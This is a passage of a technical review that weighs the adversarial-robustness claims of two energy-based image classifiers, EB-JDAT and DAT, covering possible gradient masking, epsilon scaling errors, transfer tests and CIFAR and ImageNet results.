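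It may also have run for fewer iterations than usual. The supplement gives APGD-CE results of 68.43% after one iteration, 64.97% after 10, 64.46% after 20 and 64.32% after 50. AutoAttack normally uses 100. The figure in the breakdown matches the 20-iteration result, which suggests that the attack was shortened. This makes little difference for APGD-CE but could matter more for the other attacks.

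This might also explain why AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with PGD for the JEM++ version of EB-JDAT. For eight of the nine adversarial training methods, the drop is 2.0 to 8.3 points.

### Reading the transfer attack

In a transfer test, also in the supplement, Jiang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a PGD-trained network and tried them on EB-JDAT and TRADES. EB-JDAT classified 39.06% of the PGD examples correctly and TRADES 22.57%. Three other ways of making the examples gave almost the same results, between 37.72% and 39.19% for EB-JDAT.

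This appears to be strong evidence of masking, because a transfer attack that leaves lower accuracy (39%) than white-box attacks do (64%) is a standard warning sign.

But the comparison only holds if both attacks used the same ε, and Jiang and colleagues don't state it for the transfer test. The result for TRADES suggests that it was larger than 8/255, unless they made some other mistake with that network. TRADES keeps 56.10% accuracy under white-box PGD in their own tests, and examples made on another network should do less damage than that, but they did more than twice as much.

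The white-box results at other limits help here:

| ε | APGD-CE | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 80.28% | 80.97% |
| 8/255 | 64.46% | 64.68% |
| 16/255 | 30.63% | 34.24% |
| 32/255 | 2.29% | 7.11% |

Linear interpolation between the APGD-CE values at 8/255 and 16/255 gives 39% at about 14/255. If the transfer test used a smaller ε than that, the transfer attack is stronger than the white-box attack, which is a sign of masking. At a larger ε, such as the natural choice of 16/255, the white-box attack would be stronger and there would be no sign of masking. Until someone establishes the ε, the transfer test can't count for or against EB-JDAT.

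### What the other checks answer

In the table above, accuracy falls steadily as ε grows and is close to zero at 32/255, which is fairly good evidence that the gradients lead to adversarial examples when ε is large. Running APGD-CE for 50 steps also finds more adversarial examples than running it for one, which rules out another sign of gradient masking.

Expectation over transformations (EOT) adds little, because EB-JDAT, as described, does not seem to refine images or use noise when it classifies. PGD with EOT was slightly weaker here than APGD-CE at every limit.

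Passing these checks makes crude masking unlikely, but EB-JDAT could still pass the usual tests while misleading attacks, as a model built by Popovic and colleagues does. Jiang and colleagues report no attack designed specifically for EB-JDAT. The checks also can't detect an error that affects every attack in the same way, such as a wrong ε.

### Was ε half as large as stated?

The attack on JEM++ may have run at half strength because the model takes pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. If EB-JDAT's code has the same problem, both its training and its evaluation may have used a perturbation limit of 4/255 instead of 8/255.

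A network trained and tested at half the usual limit should be more accurate on clean images and more robust at that limit than the networks in the comparison, even without the energy terms, and the ablation shows this pattern. If the limit was halved, the real accuracy at 8/255 would be the value listed at 16/255, which is 30.63% under APGD-CE. JEAT, with nearly the same weight update, scored 28.43% under AutoAttack.

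Yin and colleagues provide further evidence with a second result for SADA-JEM. They list its accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5 as 31.93%, below JEM's 40.5%. Jiang and colleagues list the opposite order under L-infinity, with SADA-JEM at 29.63% and JEM at 4.28%. JEM's accuracy is similar under an L-infinity limit of 4/255 (42.6%) and an L2 limit of 0.5 (40.5%), but far lower under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. SADA-JEM's two results are also within a few points of each other, as would be expected if its L-infinity attack had actually used 4/255.

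The SADA-JEM results probably come from different versions of the model. Yin and colleagues list the accuracy and FID of the version with five sampling steps, while Jiang and colleagues' accuracy fits the version with ten. This difference makes the high L-infinity result harder to explain, because more sampling steps made SADA-JEM less robust in its developers' tests.

A serious objection is that AutoAttack's published code expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and clips anything outside that range, which would ruin images scaled from −1 to 1. The error would therefore require modified attack code, and it still wouldn't explain FAB's failure. The half-strength explanation fits several numbers, but it is a guess that nothing in the paper confirms.

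This guess is easy to test, though, because Jiang and colleagues say they have released their code, where the scaling of pixel values and ε should be visible. EB-JDAT also appears to classify with a single deterministic pass, which would make it eligible for RobustBench's standard evaluation. Every EB-JDAT score given here comes from the team that designed it, so the robust accuracy of 64% to 66% is best treated as unconfirmed until someone else attacks the trained weights.

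### Dual Adversarial Training

DAT addresses a different problem, the instability of Langevin training. Its forerunner is *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, a 2022 paper by Yin, Li and Rohde. They trained a network to tell real images from attacked ones, which were made by starting from images outside the training distribution, and showed that the network learns a kind of energy function. The network generated realistic images and was stable to train, but it had no classes and needed an explicit penalty on steep gradients.

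Yin and colleagues brought this idea into JEM. They begin with a network that has already gone through ordinary adversarial training, and then continue training it with two losses. Each step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Attack a labelled image with ten steps of PGD within an L2 distance of 0.5, and compute the cross-entropy of the result with its true label.
2. Take an image from outside the training set, from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, and pick a class at random.
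3. Move that image in steps of fixed length so as to lower its joint energy with the chosen class, with no limit on the total distance and no added noise. The number of steps, T, rises during training to a maximum of 40 or 50.
4. Train the network to give low energy to a real image and high energy to the image from step 3.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Step 3 does the job of JEM's sampler. Step 4 replaces JEM's likelihood term with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for telling two kinds of input apart. Write x̂ for the finished image from step 3 and s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x))), which is close to 1 at low energy and close to 0 at high energy. The gradient of this loss is

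[1 − s(x)] ∇E(x) − s(x̂) ∇E(x̂)

Without the two weights, this would be JEM's gradient. The weights address the failure that Grathwohl and colleagues described, in which a rare sample with very high energy dominates the update. With E(x̂) = 20, the weight on that sample is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so it has almost no influence. Similarly, the update stops lowering the energy of a real image once that energy is very low.

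### What DAT gives up

The weights also change what the network learns. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a proof that the ideal solution has E(x) = 0 for every image that can occur in the data. A common kind of photograph and a rare one then have the same density. DAT learns which images are possible, whereas JEM's training is at least intended to capture how probable they are. (The proof assumes unlimited data and capacity, and a search in step 3 that always finds the lowest energy. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a search with few steps does not do this.)

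DAT therefore uses the formulas of a joint energy-based classifier, but it is no longer a likelihood model in the sense that Grathwohl and colleagues intended. This may not matter for robustness, since image likelihood did little to improve JEM's robustness to strong attacks.

JEM's developers hoped that energy training would make a classifier robust, but in DAT, adversarial training also makes the energy training stable. The 2022 method needed its gradient penalty because the energy could otherwise become very steep around real images. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training already limits this steepness. They draw on a result by Roth and colleagues that adversarial training restrains how much any small change to the input can alter the logits, which also bounds the gradient of each logit.

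The theory is exact only for small ε, but an experiment on ImageNet supports it. The gradients stayed bounded when Yin and colleagues used adversarial training for the classification loss, but grew by orders of magnitude when they used ordinary cross-entropy.

Batch normalisation caused trouble here as well. With it enabled, the energy loss oscillated and did not converge, so the batch normalisation statistics were frozen after the first stage.

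### DAT's results

Yin and colleagues ran AutoAttack with L2 perturbation limits of 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on ImageNet. Their CIFAR network is a Wide-ResNet-34-10, which is larger than JEM's. RATIO, by Augustin and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a penalty for confident predictions near images from outside the training distribution.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 | FID |
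|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10, RATIO | 92.23% | 76.25% | 21.96 |
| CIFAR-10, DAT with T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10, DAT with T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100, DAT with T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
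| ImageNet ResNet-50, DAT with T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |

On CIFAR-10, DAT with T = 40 matches the robustness of the adversarially trained network and generates much better images. On the harder datasets it is less accurate, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100.

Larger T improves the images but lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Yang, Su and Ji also found that longer sampling chains made SADA-JEM less robust, although its clean accuracy went up. Yin and colleagues suggest that the two losses conflict because the energy loss favours features of unaltered images, while robust classification benefits from heavily altered training images.

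Yin and colleagues report their largest gain with ConvNeXt-Large, a newer architecture, on which DAT scores 56.40% on ImageNet and the adversarially trained network 33.38%. This comparison is unfair because the test used L2 attacks, while the adversarially trained network had trained against L-infinity attacks. They also trained a version of DAT against L-infinity attacks, which allows a fair comparison. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, that version scored 57.94% and the adversarially trained network 59.40%. DAT's clean accuracy was also 1.7 points lower, but it improved FID from 44.46 to 4.11.

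### How far to trust DAT's figures

DAT's robustness figures are easier to believe than EB-JDAT's because they are close to those of the network it started from. The ablation is consistent with this. Adding the energy loss to adversarial training, with the same image alterations for both losses, changed robust accuracy from 75.73% to 75.93% and lowered FID from 33.04 to 15.35. Using milder alterations for the energy loss lowered FID to 9.07 and robust accuracy to 75.66%. Shifting weight from one loss to the other changed robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

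Yin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training with five random seeds. None of the runs diverged, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was only 0.07 points. They chose the final checkpoint by its FID, so they didn't inflate the robust accuracy by picking the most robust checkpoint on the test set.

The second stage adds a modest amount of computation, bringing the estimated total for CIFAR-10 to 1.41 times that of adversarial training with T = 40. It took 10 hours on four AMD MI210 accelerators. The ConvNeXt-Large model took 20 hours on eight of the faster MI300s. Both training times assume a robust network is already available for the first stage.

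DAT doesn't need the outside images either. In their conference slides, Yin and colleagues compare two versions with T = 50, one that starts step 3 from outside images and one that starts it from random noise. FID was 7.57 with the images and 13.72 with noise, and the paper says clean and robust accuracy were about the same.

DAT's robustness was tested less thoroughly than EB-JDAT's. Results for AutoAttack's four attacks are not reported separately, and there is no transfer test. These gaps matter less when the claim is only that a model matches a well-understood method, but the energy loss could in principle have made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker and so hidden a small drop in robustness. Here too, the developers measured the scores themselves. The code is public, and DAT classifies an image with a single pass through the network, so others can attack it with standard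 tools.

The two methods can't be ranked from these results. Yin and colleagues tested DAT on CIFAR-10 only under L2 attacks, with a larger network, while Jiang and colleagues tested EB-JDAT on it only under L-infinity attacks. As the earlier cross-norm comparison showed, networks trained against L2 attacks typically lose about 30 points when the test changes from an L2 limit of 0.5 to an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so DAT's 75.75% would probably fall to the mid-40s under the test used for EB-JDAT. A proper comparison would use a version of DAT trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10.
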